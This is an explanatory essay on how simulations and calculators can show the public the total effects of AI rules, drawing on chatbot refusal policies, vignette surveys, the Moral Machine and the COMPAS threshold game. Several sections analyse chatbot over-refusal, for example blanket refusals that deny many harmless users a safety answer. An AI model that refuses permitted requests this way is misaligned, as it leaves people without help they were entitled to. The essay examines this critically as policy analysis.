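# Interactive simulations that show the public the aggregate consequences of AI rules

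## Judging one case and judging a rule

An interactive simulation of an AI rule is a program or game in which people change the rule and see an estimate of its aggregate consequences. The rule is a standing instruction that fixes how an AI system acts in every case of a kind, such as "refuse requests of this type" or "flag every file that scores above 70". Its aggregate consequences are its total effects across all the people and cases it affects, including who gains and who loses. Most of the evidence on such tools comes from climate policy, public budgets and welfare services, because few researchers have tested them on AI rules.

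The companies that build chatbots write the rules for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic reports that the text directly shapes Claude's behavior. The public has had some say. In an experiment by Anthropic (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on candidate principles for a chatbot or added their own, and the company turned their 38,252 votes into a list of 75 principles. One principle is to choose the response that is "the least dangerous or hateful". Someone who votes on that principle is judging a rule, but cannot tell from its wording how many ordinary questions a chatbot would refuse under it.

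### One message from a million people

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find online. Anthropic therefore thinks it is probably fine for Claude to explain which products to keep apart and why.

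A survey might ask the question about one invented user, a man who has just quarreled with his neighbor. Many readers would want the chatbot to refuse him. But the chatbot has no information about the quarrel. OpenAI points out that an assistant rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. It receives a line of text and treats everyone who types that line the same way. If a million people send the message and 100 of them mean harm (an invented figure), a refusal denies 999,900 people a safety warning and withholds information that the other 100 could look up in a minute.

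Judging a single case can also lead to too much help, as when an honest vaccine researcher asks for details of a dangerous pathogen and helping seems right. In Anthropic's view, some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. The decision depends on how many senders of each kind there are and what each could do with the answer, which can't be learned from a description of one sender. Anthropic concludes that Claude's responses are "more like policies than individual choices".

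The share of cases that have some property, such as harmful intent, is the base rate. Companies seldom publish one, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives one from an analysis of 250,000 conversations in a single week. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000, so the figure rests on about five conversations. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of the total. If all the violations fell within that group, their share of it would be about one in 250. Both figures are correct but leave very different impressions, so anyone who builds a simulation has to decide which one to display.

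The same uniformity appears when an AI system assesses files. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a study of language models as judges, describes an earlier experiment in which GPT followed the relevant precedent whether or not the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, while human judges apparently did respond to sympathy. Uniform treatment is not always better, however. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) defends discretion where an algorithm misses facts that matter in an individual case, and considers letting a person override it when the data are wrong or unusual. Even then, someone must set a general rule for which files a person reviews.

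### Why the two judgments come apart

A case judgment is an opinion on what should happen in one described situation, and a rule judgment is an opinion on which rule should govern all such situations. Lawyers have long known that it is difficult to get from one to the other, because common-law judges make general law while settling a particular dispute. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that this produces inferior law whenever the dispute is unrepresentative of the events the new rule will cover. The judge wants to treat the people in the courtroom fairly, and everyone else the rule will bind is absent. *The Trouble with Cases* extends the argument to regulation that follows a notorious event, and attributes the problem to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

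Studies of health care show that ordinary people judge individual cases and general rules differently, but not always in the same direction. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* reports on dialogues in which participants accepted limits on access in general terms, then leaned toward exceptions once they discussed individual (fictitious) patients. In a preregistered experiment with 1,067 people, *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* found that participants were more willing to support withdrawing a treatment as a bedside decision than as a policy, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. No fixed correction will convert case judgments into rule judgments, so anyone who wants to know what people think of a rule has to ask about it directly.

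Cases remain useful for finding out what a rule means. In *PolicyCraft* (2025), Kuo, Chen and colleagues built a system in which university students wrote their own course policies on AI by voting on concrete cases. In the paper's example, a group revises a ban on all AI use in reading responses after considering a student who is not a native English speaker and uses AI to correct grammar. The revised policy permits such help. Kuo and colleagues warn that people often draft a policy from one scenario without asking what it does in others. A wider set of cases helps, but even a good set does not show how many students are in each position.

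### What a participant sees and does

In a vignette survey, participants read short invented situations, usually with details varied at random, and respond with a choice or rating. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed participants two fictional patients side by side, with facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how many dependents they had. Participants chose which patient should get the only available kidney, and made 60 such choices in a session. The Moral Machine, a website about whom a self-driving car should spare, works similarly.

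A calculator turns a rule into totals by arithmetic. For the chemicals question, a participant might see the number of people asking, the share who intend harm, and a slider for the threshold, the score above which the system refuses. Moving the slider changes the counts of harmless people refused and harmful people helped. The calculator does not model how people react.

In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow simple rules and respond to one another, and the totals emerge from their behavior. A participant sets the AI's rule, starts the run and watches a map or a set of curves change over simulated weeks. Users who are refused an answer might reword the question, pass the new wording to friends or switch to another chatbot, so a strict rule could prevent less harm than a calculator that ignores these reactions would predict. In participatory modeling, people affected by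 the subject help build or revise the model. Some newer versions replace the simple individuals with LLM agents, simulated people whose words and choices come from a large language model.

In a policy simulator, the participant chooses a whole package of options, sees computed or listed consequences for each, and often has to stay within a budget or some other limit. Neijens, de Ridder and Saris (1992) developed an early, similar tool on paper, the Choice Questionnaire, in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*. It gives respondents the options in a decision and the consequences of each before they choose. Respondents also evaluate the consequences, but according to *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys*, they remain free to choose an option other than the one their evaluations favor.

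A serious game is played mainly for learning, research or consultation. Participants take roles and make moves, usually with other players over several rounds. One player might run a chatbot's safety team with too few staff to review every complaint, while another plays a user whose requests the chatbot keeps refusing. Researchers get a record of what people did under pressure, which may differ from what they would say they support.

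### Five tests of a better judgment

Pollsters had to define a "better" opinion well before AI made the problem pressing. *Opinion Quality in Public-Opinion Research* (Price and Neijens, 1997) examined techniques meant to collect better-informed or more deliberative opinions than ordinary surveys do, and asked what "quality" in an opinion means. For judgments about AI rules, five tests make "better" measurable: whether the judgment is informed, consistent, stable over time, unaffected by irrelevant design changes, and still endorsed by people who live under the rule.

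An informed participant knows what the rule does, and researchers can measure this with a short quiz. One question might be how many of every 100 people the rule refuses meant harm. Researchers can then compare the average error of people who used a simulation with that of people who only read the rule. The correct answers need to come from outside the simulation, because otherwise the quiz only measures whether people read the screen.

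A person is consistent when their judgments about cases fit the rule they prefer, and the measure is the share of people who are consistent. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians to give one treatment, in most versions a ventilator, to one of several Covid-19 patients. Patient A had a 25% chance of survival and would live 11 more years if he or she survived. Patient B had a 21% chance and would live 15 more years. Participants then picked a favorite from ten general policies. Three of the policies determined which patient should get the treatment, and among people who favored one of those three, 43% of laypeople and 44% of clinicians had chosen a different patient. Some of them may have gotten the arithmetic wrong, since one of the policies multiplies survival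 chance by life expectancy. Without that policy, the figures fall to 31% and 27%. A person's favorite policy may not be their only consideration, though Heydari and colleagues answer that a policy, by definition, applies across all cases, and that participants could have written in their own. A mismatch does not show whether the person should change the case judgment or the rule judgment.

Researchers test whether judgments are stable by asking the same question again later. Boerstler and colleagues had participants make the same six choices about which patient should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and counted how often each participant picked the patient they usually chose. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, answers matched the usual choice at least 99% of the time for easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for controversial ones. Both samples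 are small, and the studies measured individual consistency, so a population's average could stay the same even if its members' answers changed. A good test also keeps the information constant between sessions, because changing one's mind after learning something new is different from drift.

Irrelevant design changes include the order of the options, the starting position of a slider and the presence of an option that nobody should want. Designers can measure the effect of such a detail by randomly assigning people to two versions that differ only in that detail and comparing the rules each group chooses. Heydari and colleagues added a third patient who was worse than Patient B in both respects. Hardly anyone chose the third patient, yet B's share among clinicians rose from 37% to 45%. B's share among laypeople also rose in the ventilator scenario, from 38% to 48%, but not in a similar scenario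 about the drug remdesivir. The effect is real but somewhat inconsistent, so designers need to test their own screens rather than apply a general correction.

Endorsement takes the longest to measure. Some months after a rule takes effect, researchers ask the people under it whether they would keep it. They report separately the answers of people the rule refused, flagged or otherwise disadvantaged, because an average can hide them. In the Covid-19 study, for example, older laypeople gave lower ratings to policies that favored the young. Kuo and colleagues came close to this test. Students backed the policies written with PolicyCraft more strongly than those written with a comparison system, and the courses adopted the policies after instructors and students had refined them. But these students had helped write the policies and had not yet spent a term under them.

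The list deliberately omits agreement with experts. Experts know more facts, but the quiz already gives credit for facts, and experts have no obvious advantage on the rest. Heydari and colleagues found clinicians about as inconsistent as the laypeople. Scoring simulations on agreement with the designer would reward the ones that pushed people hardest toward the designer's opinion. This worry has a basis in practice. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on particular settings without letting them make the main decisions. Critics they cite call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that somebody else has fixed.

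### Facts, values and the central question

Two people may disagree about the chemicals rule because they disagree about facts. One might think that a tenth of the people asking are dangerous, and the other that almost none are. A simulation with sound data can correct whichever of them is wrong. They may still disagree after seeing the same numbers, because one would accept 10,000 frustrated parents to stop a single poisoning and the other would not. Computation can't settle that. OpenAI says of ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". But a simulation can still show the two people that they agree about what the rule would do and disagree about whether it is worth it.

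In practice, facts and value judgments are hard to separate in a simulation. Nobody has measured many of the relevant base rates, so a designer has to guess, and the guess looks like data on the screen. Choosing what to count is also a value judgment. A display that shows how many poisonings were prevented, but not how many people were left without a warning, could favor refusal even if every number were accurate.

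The central question is whether people who change a rule and see its totals before judging it do better on the five tests than people who answer a vignette survey. They might be expected to, since totals supply the base rates and the absent parties that a single case leaves out. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* describes an evaluation in which people declined the Choice Questionnaire about as rarely as ordinary opinion surveys, so the method can reach representative samples without an unusually patient public.

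The opposing expectation is that the totals replace the public's judgment with the modeler's. The modeler chooses which effects to count, the base rate and the available options, and a participant who trusts the simulation accepts all of those choices, perhaps without noticing them. Both expectations could hold for the same tool, since its users might score well on the quiz and still choose a different rule when the slider starts at a different position.

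## What vignette surveys measure and what they miss

A vignette survey measures how much each detail of a case changes what people choose. One common design, the conjoint experiment, dates from the early 1970s. Market researchers use it to learn what consumers want from a product. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) worked out when a conjoint experiment's results count as evidence of cause and effect.

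### From choices to an average effect

The researcher lists the attributes of a case and the values each can take. In a survey about a self-driving car with failed brakes, the attributes might be the age of the people in its path and whether they are crossing with the light. A computer assembles two descriptions, choosing the values in each at random, and the participant picks one. After many choices, the researcher compares how often people picked descriptions with each value.

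Because the survey assigns each character's traits at random, researchers can estimate how each trait affects people's choices. Outside the survey, doctors tend to be older and richer than students, so a preference for saving doctors might be a preference for saving the rich. In the survey, doctors and students are equally likely to be rich, so over many choices wealth can't explain why respondents save one group more often than the other.

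Hainmueller and colleagues call the result the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people choose a description when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same, averaged over all combinations of everything else. For age, in the car example, it is:

average effect of age = Σ p(r) × (Pr(spared | child, r) − Pr(spared | older person, r))

Here r is one combination of the remaining attributes, p(r) is the share of cases with that combination, Pr is a probability, and Σ means the sum over all combinations.

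Suppose that in every case participants must choose between sparing a child and sparing an older person, and that both are crossing with the light or both against it (the figures here are invented). When both cross with the light, participants spare the child in 65 of 100 choices and the older person in 35, a difference of 30 percentage points. When both cross against it, the split is 80 to 20, a difference of 60 points. If each kind of case makes up half of the survey, the average effect is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60, or 45 points. When the computer draws every attribute independently, researchers can get the same result by subtracting the share of all older people spared (27.5%) from the share of all children spared (72.5%).

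The method assumes that an answer does not depend on the cases a participant saw earlier, or on which description came first. Researchers can check both assumptions against their data. They need no theory of how people decide, but they do have to choose the weights p(r), which affect the result. If 90% of the pedestrians in such accidents were crossing with the light, the same answers would give an average effect of 33 points.

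### The Moral Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind on an AI rule is the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor sees a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone and chooses whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes babies, athletes, executives, homeless people and pets.

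Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six attributes: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The site also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could sample. Users only judge cases, though the designers call the site a "serious game". At the end of a session, users see a summary of their own choices beside the average user's, but not what would happen on the roads if cars followed those choices.

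The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones, so they spared the young about three times in four when choosing between the two. They had weak preferences for sparing women, sparing pedestrians and leaving the car on its course. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, and no preference reversed when they were grouped by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion.

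Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, labeled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France.

The findings on age conflict with the only official guidelines at the time. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not say governments should defer to public opinion on this, but they warn of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. They also concede that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent any country, so policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) went further in a letter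 to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

### Adding the option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine must choose which people a self-driving car kills, so they can't say that it should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format had created some of the preferences it recorded. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. About half had two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. Of the people with two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

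The extra option produced the reversal. Bigman and Gray asked people to judge rules, while the Moral Machine collects judgments of cases, but this difference doesn't explain the result, because the group with two options also judged rules and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car decided by features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and the other also took account of age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

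In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's designers questioned the wording of the options. The first two mention killing and the third does not. An equally accurate version of the third, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", would probably attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

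The reply also contains new data. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could open a page with a slider for each factor, such as one running from saving younger lives to saving older lives, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the sliders still showed preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. The results clearly differed only for social status. Users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the sliders. The designers suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

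The slider settings are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of users. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, taken from the dilemmas they had just completed, so a user who made only small adjustments would confirm the estimate. The designers found the same pattern among sliders that users had moved, which helps, but a user could move a slider and still leave it near its starting point.

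Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) observe in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that the third option, "treat them equally", does not tell a car what to do. If a woman is in its path and swerving would kill a man, a car that ignores gender must still kill one of them. The researchers prefer the term "impartiality", which means only that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. A programmer must still add a procedure, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two. Staying on course is impartial, but it gives the woman no chance of surviving, so not everyone would call it equal.

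Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas, in which the third option was always one of those three procedures. Participants chose it 68% of the time overall, with 76% for staying on course, 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. The dilemma mattered more than the procedure. While 90% were impartial between a man and a woman and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, only 41% were impartial between a child and an elderly person. Bigman and Gray had found 77% support for treating young and old equally with their first wording and 61% with their second. These three figures on age are not strictly comparable, because the sample of 102 is small and the questions differ in several ways. Still, support for ignoring age was lower when the option spelled out what the car would do, and these surveys do not establish a settled public view on age.

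The result for alternation is also hard to interpret. A car company can alternate only over a series of crashes, but each question described a single crash. Participants may have disliked alternation as a rule, or they may have found it an odd answer to a question about one crash.

### Making the case more vivid

Another response to the critics is to make the dilemmas more like real life. In November 2021, researchers surveyed 406 people about eight dilemmas, using somewhat more realistic drawings than the Moral Machine's. They showed the scene from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker, gave some participants only 15 seconds to answer, and added a "no preference" button. Participants wanted the car to swerve, which put its passengers at risk, in 62.5% of 3,158 answers, and to continue in 18.6%. They had no preference in the other 18.9%, which a survey that forced a choice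 would not have recorded. The time limit made participants more likely to choose swerving, while the viewpoint had no significant effect. As in the Moral Machine, people favored larger groups and those who obeyed the traffic light. The dilemmas did not mention age, gender or status, so the survey can't settle the argument over equal treatment.

*Goodness behind a wheel* lists several weaknesses of written dilemmas: they leave out context, may not arouse the emotions that go with real moral judgments, and mean different things to readers with different backgrounds. With a virtual reality headset, participants can instead stand in the road or sit in the car.

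How a traffic dilemma is presented seems to make little difference to people's decisions. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared six conditions that differed in how abstract the scene was, whether participants wore a headset and how much time they had. Participants made similar moral decisions in all six, and the researchers concluded that the methods measure much the same thing.

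Classic moral dilemmas give larger differences. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. *Virtual Morality (2016)* reports that 10% of participants who read the dilemma found pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 63.3% pushed in virtual reality. In the standard trolley dilemma, one can divert the trolley toward a single victim. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality (2025)* lists two experiments on this dilemma. In the first, 40 people sacrificed the one to save the many 95% of the time in virtual reality and 76% of the time in text. In the second, with 116 people, the figures were 89% with a headset and 67% on a desktop screen.

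People may do things in a simulated emergency that they would not defend, so it would be a mistake to treat the virtual answer in the footbridge experiment as the true one. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality (2021)*, similar shares of participants thought they had decided correctly on paper (76.6%) and in virtual reality (70.0%). But some people in virtual reality explained their choice as an error or an impulse, and nobody did on paper. Impulses are of interest to someone who studies drivers, but a company that writes a rule for its cars months in advance has time to think and presumably wants the public's considered opinion.

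A virtual reality headset shows participants one crash in more detail. They learn how it looks and perhaps how it feels, but nothing about the other crashes in which the same program would determine the outcome.

### Why researchers keep using vignettes

Vignette surveys can estimate the effects of many attributes with relatively few respondents. In an experiment on presidential candidates, Hainmueller and colleagues had 311 respondents judge a total of 1,733 pairs. That was enough to estimate the separate effects of eight attributes, including religion and military service, although the attributes could combine into 186,624 different candidates. Participants also need no training, so researchers can reach something close to a cross-section of a country. Bigman and Gray recruited British participants in six days and American participants in seven, in samples meant to match the population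 on age, gender and ethnicity. A tool that takes an hour to learn would probably lose many of these people.

Researchers can also use a vignette experiment to tell which details changed people's answers and by how much. Someone who rejects an AI rule after using a simulation might be reacting to the number of people harmed, to who those people are, or to the color of the chart. Hainmueller and colleagues add that people may answer vignettes more honestly, because a description with many attributes gives them several respectable reasons for any choice.

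Choices on a screen can also resemble real ones. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers about immigrants with a record of actual behavior. When respondents evaluated two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects were on average within 2 percentage points of the real ones. But a later comparison of hiring vignettes with a field experiment found a poor match, even after the researchers removed respondents who gave socially desirable answers or made little effort. Nobody has a comparable record of the public's real choices about rules for self-driving cars or chatbots.

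The best argument for vignettes is that they do not require a model of society, so they avoid the guesses about base rates and reactions that a simulation depends on. Vignettes also suit questions about considerations that do not depend on totals. For example, someone who believes that a car must never select its victims by gender, whatever the numbers, can say so about a single case if the survey offers that answer.

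The attributes in a conjoint experiment can describe a policy as well as a person. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest using the method to predict which combinations of measures in a major reform would be popular. A survey could compare two chatbot rules by listing how many harmless requests each refuses and how many harmful ones it stops. This would address much of the criticism below, but someone would have to calculate the numbers first, so the survey would still depend on a model.

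### What a single case leaves out

Base rates are first lost in the formula's weights. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2021), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% showed every value of an attribute equally often. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 people chose between invented politicians. The original analysis had found almost no effect of gender in races for Congress. But the equal frequencies had made two-thirds of the invented Republicans neutral or pro-choice on abortion, when only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators were. With weights taken from the real Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, opposite effects that the original near-zero average had hidden.

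Better weights correct the researcher's estimate, but they don't inform the participant, who still sees one case at a time. Every Moral Machine session of 13 dilemmas includes two about age, regardless of how often cars face such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues consider that frequency extremely hard to estimate. They also argue that it doesn't matter, because society has to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. This is a fair reason to have a rule, but frequency still matters in choosing one, since a feature that saves a life every decade may not be worth having if it makes the car brake less reliably every day.

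Vignettes also leave out uncertainty. In the Moral Machine, the car recognizes every character and predicts every death with complete certainty, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Suppose instead that a car classifies 95% of children and 95% of adults correctly, and that it passes 100 children and 1,900 adults (these figures are also invented). It will recognize 95 of the children and mistake 95 of the adults for children, so half of the people it protects as children will be adults. Many people who would spare the child in a drawing might not support a rule that works like this, but they can't find that out from the drawing.

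In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques objects to the use of single cases. Like Anthropic, Jaques treats an algorithm's choices as policies and considers what kind of world each rule would create. Jaques asks the reader to picture a supermarket parking lot where every car spares the baby in the stroller over the elderly pedestrian, a choice that may look right in a single case. Children run about safely while the cars veer toward old people, who in effect lose the freedom to go shopping. Jaques similarly argues that a preference for sparing people who cross legally amounts, as a policy, to the death penalty for jaywalking.

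Jaques's parking lot example is itself a guess about aggregate effects, and it probably exaggerates them. Jaques writes that the elderly would be "almost certain to be run over", but if brakes fail once in many millions of trips, the rule would hardly ever apply and older shoppers would notice no difference. The danger is greater if cars also use age in ordinary driving. Awad and colleagues mention these more common situations, in which harm is possible but not certain and the car must divide the risk among the people around it. A car that always left a little more room for children and a little less for the old would apply that preference on every trip. Whether Jaques is right about the parking lot therefore depends on how often the rule would apply, which neither the dilemma nor the objection specifies.

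People would also change their behavior in response to the rule. Jaques argues that if cars swerve onto the sidewalk to avoid anyone in the road, walking in the road becomes safer, and pedestrians will do it. The rule then produces more of the situations it was meant to handle. A survey can't reveal this, however many cases it contains, because the researcher decides where the pedestrians in a vignette stand. Thinking about the whole pattern also suggests solutions that the survey's two options exclude, such as guardrails, better-placed crosswalks and clearer sightlines, which would leave the car with fewer such choices.

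Jaques recognizes that the Moral Machine succeeded partly because it was fun, and asks whether anyone could build "a gamified interface for the structural questions". Only controlled trials could show whether such an interface would improve anyone's judgment.

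## Calculators that turn a rule into totals

The simplest tool for showing people the total effects of a rule is a calculator. It uses a fixed set of cases, each with a score from an AI system and an outcome that someone has already checked. As the user makes the score threshold stricter, the rule lets through fewer harmful cases and stops more harmless ones, and the calculator updates both counts.

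### A filter for a million requests

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter stops 90 malicious requests and misses 10. It also blocks 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The company could truthfully advertise that the filter is right 95% of the time, even though fewer than 2 in every 1,000 blocked requests are malicious.

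Whether the filter is worth having depends on how much harm each malicious request would do and how much each blocked user loses. Let b be the base rate of malicious requests, c the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Let H be the harm prevented by stopping one malicious request, and L the benefit lost by blocking one harmless request. Harm prevented equals benefit lost when:

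b × c × H = (1 − b) × f × L

The number of requests cancels out. Dividing both sides by b × c × L gives the break-even point as a ratio:

H / L = (1 − b) × f / (b × c)

Here the ratio is 555.5. The filter does more good than harm only if stopping one malicious request is worth more than 555.5 harmless users getting their answers. The ratio changes greatly with the base rate, although the filter in every row of this table is the same:

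| Malicious requests per million | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 49,995 | 555.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 55.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 |

The formula can also give the base rate at which the filter breaks even. If someone would accept k blocked users to stop one malicious request, that rate is f / (f + c × k). A person who would accept 100 should want this filter only where at least one request in 1,801 is malicious. For a person who would accept 1,000, the figure is one in 18,001. At the original base rate of one in 10,000, only the second person should want the filter, but at one in 1,000 both should. The calculator therefore also shows how good an estimate of the base rate has to be. If every plausible estimate is on the same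 side of a person's break-even point, the uncertainty doesn't affect that person's choice.

These figures are for a strict threshold. Suppose a more lenient one catches 60 of the 100 malicious requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,999. Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops 30 more malicious requests and blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 1,333 for each additional malicious request stopped. The strict setting's overall average is only 555.5. Someone who would accept 1,000 blocked harmless requests for each malicious one stopped should therefore prefer the strict filter to no filter, but the lenient filter to both. A good calculator shows how the last move of the slider changed each count, as well as the totals.

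Users can also find a different rule by looking at the totals. In Anthropic's election figures, about one in 50,000 conversations is a violation. In a million such conversations, the invented strict filter would stop 18 of the 20 violations and block 49,999 harmless conversations. But only about 5,100 of the million concern elections. If all the violations are among those 5,100, and the company can reliably identify election conversations, applying the filter only to them would stop the same 18 violations and block 254 harmless conversations.

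Like any calculator's totals, these leave out how people react to the rule. They also count every malicious request equally. If one of the 10 missed requests would do more damage than the other 99 combined, stopping 90 would prevent less than half of the damage.

### The courtroom game

In 2019, Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray built a calculator for MIT Technology Review about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US judges see when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 means roughly a 10% chance of a new arrest, 2 means roughly 20%, and so on. The data cover more than 7,200 people whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The calculator shows a random sample of 500 Black and white defendants as dots, filled in if the police arrested the person again. The user moves a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes to jail.

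The player starts with imaginary defendants whom the score separates perfectly, and quickly finds a threshold with no errors. The game then shows the real outcomes, and any threshold now means jailing some people who were not arrested again and releasing some who were. As a guide, the game offers the English judge William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

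The maxim alone does not determine a threshold. Hao and Stray seem to apply it to percentages, since the solution they later present releases 75% of the people with a new arrest and jails 9% of those without one. It could also mean that jailing one harmless person is as bad as releasing ten who will be arrested again. On that reading, a judge should jail someone only if the chance of a new arrest exceeds 10 in 11, or 91%. On the game's scale, only defendants with a score of 10 would be jailed.

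Next the game separates the dots by race, which COMPAS does not use to calculate its scores. At the default threshold, the rule jails 16% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest and 7% of the white ones. The game describes this default inconsistently. It first sets the threshold at "7 or higher", which would jail a defendant with a score of 7, but later places it between 7 and 8, which would release the same person. The percentages fit the second description, because lowering the white threshold to between 6 and 7, which is the same as "7 or higher", raises the white figure from 7% to about 9%.

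The game's solution equalizes the error rates by combining that white threshold with a Black threshold between 8 and 9. The rule now needlessly jails about 9% of each group. But a white defendant with a score of 7 or 8 goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same score goes home, even though the score predicts the same chance of a new arrest for both. More white defendants go to jail needlessly than before, and separate thresholds by race may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The player must then try a single threshold again, and the game displays the message "There is no solution."

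### Why equal errors and equal scores conflict

The game explains the conflict in words: if one group has more arrests, more of its members will have high scores, both correctly and incorrectly. Counts make this more exact. In the Broward data, 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, or 520 and 390 out of every 1,000. Suppose a rule jails half of the people who go on to a new arrest and 20% of everyone else (these rates are invented). Of 1,000 Black defendants, it jails 260 + 96 = 356, 73% of whom have a new arrest. Of 1,000 white defendants, it jails 195 + 122 = 317, 62% of whom do. The error rates are equal, but Black defendants labeled "high risk" are more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants with the same label.

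The letters from the filter example give the general result. Let b be a group's rearrest rate, c the share of people with a new arrest whom the rule jails, and f the share of the others whom it jails. Let P be the share of jailed people who have a new arrest, which is what "high risk" means in practice. Then P = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f), and solving for f gives:

f = c × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

If "high risk" means the same in both groups, P is the same. If the rule also catches the same share of the people with a new arrest, c is the same. Then only b / (1 − b) differs. It is 1.08 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so needless jailing must be about 1.7 times as common among Black defendants. Equal rearrest rates would remove the conflict. Perfect prediction would too, because P would be 1 and f would be zero. The actual gap of 16% to 7% is wider than 1.7 to 1, which is possible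 because c and P can also differ between groups at a single threshold.

Strictly, this derivation applies to the label "high risk". With a ten-point score, an unusual spread of scores could give both groups the same error rates at one threshold, but the label would still predict a new arrest better in one group than in the other.

The rearrest rates depend on the police as well as the defendants. Suppose that 65% of each group committed a new crime, and that the police arrested 80% of the Black offenders and 60% of the white ones (these figures are also invented). The rearrest rates would be 52% and 39%, as in the game, and every count on the screen would stay the same, even though the groups were equally likely to reoffend. The game mentions that the police have disproportionately targeted minorities, but it has no control that lets the player vary this. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness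 Deconstructed* that much of the research on fair algorithms neglects such problems with crime data. The paper also argues that social context can undermine any analysis restricted to a system's outputs, and a threshold calculator is restricted in this way.

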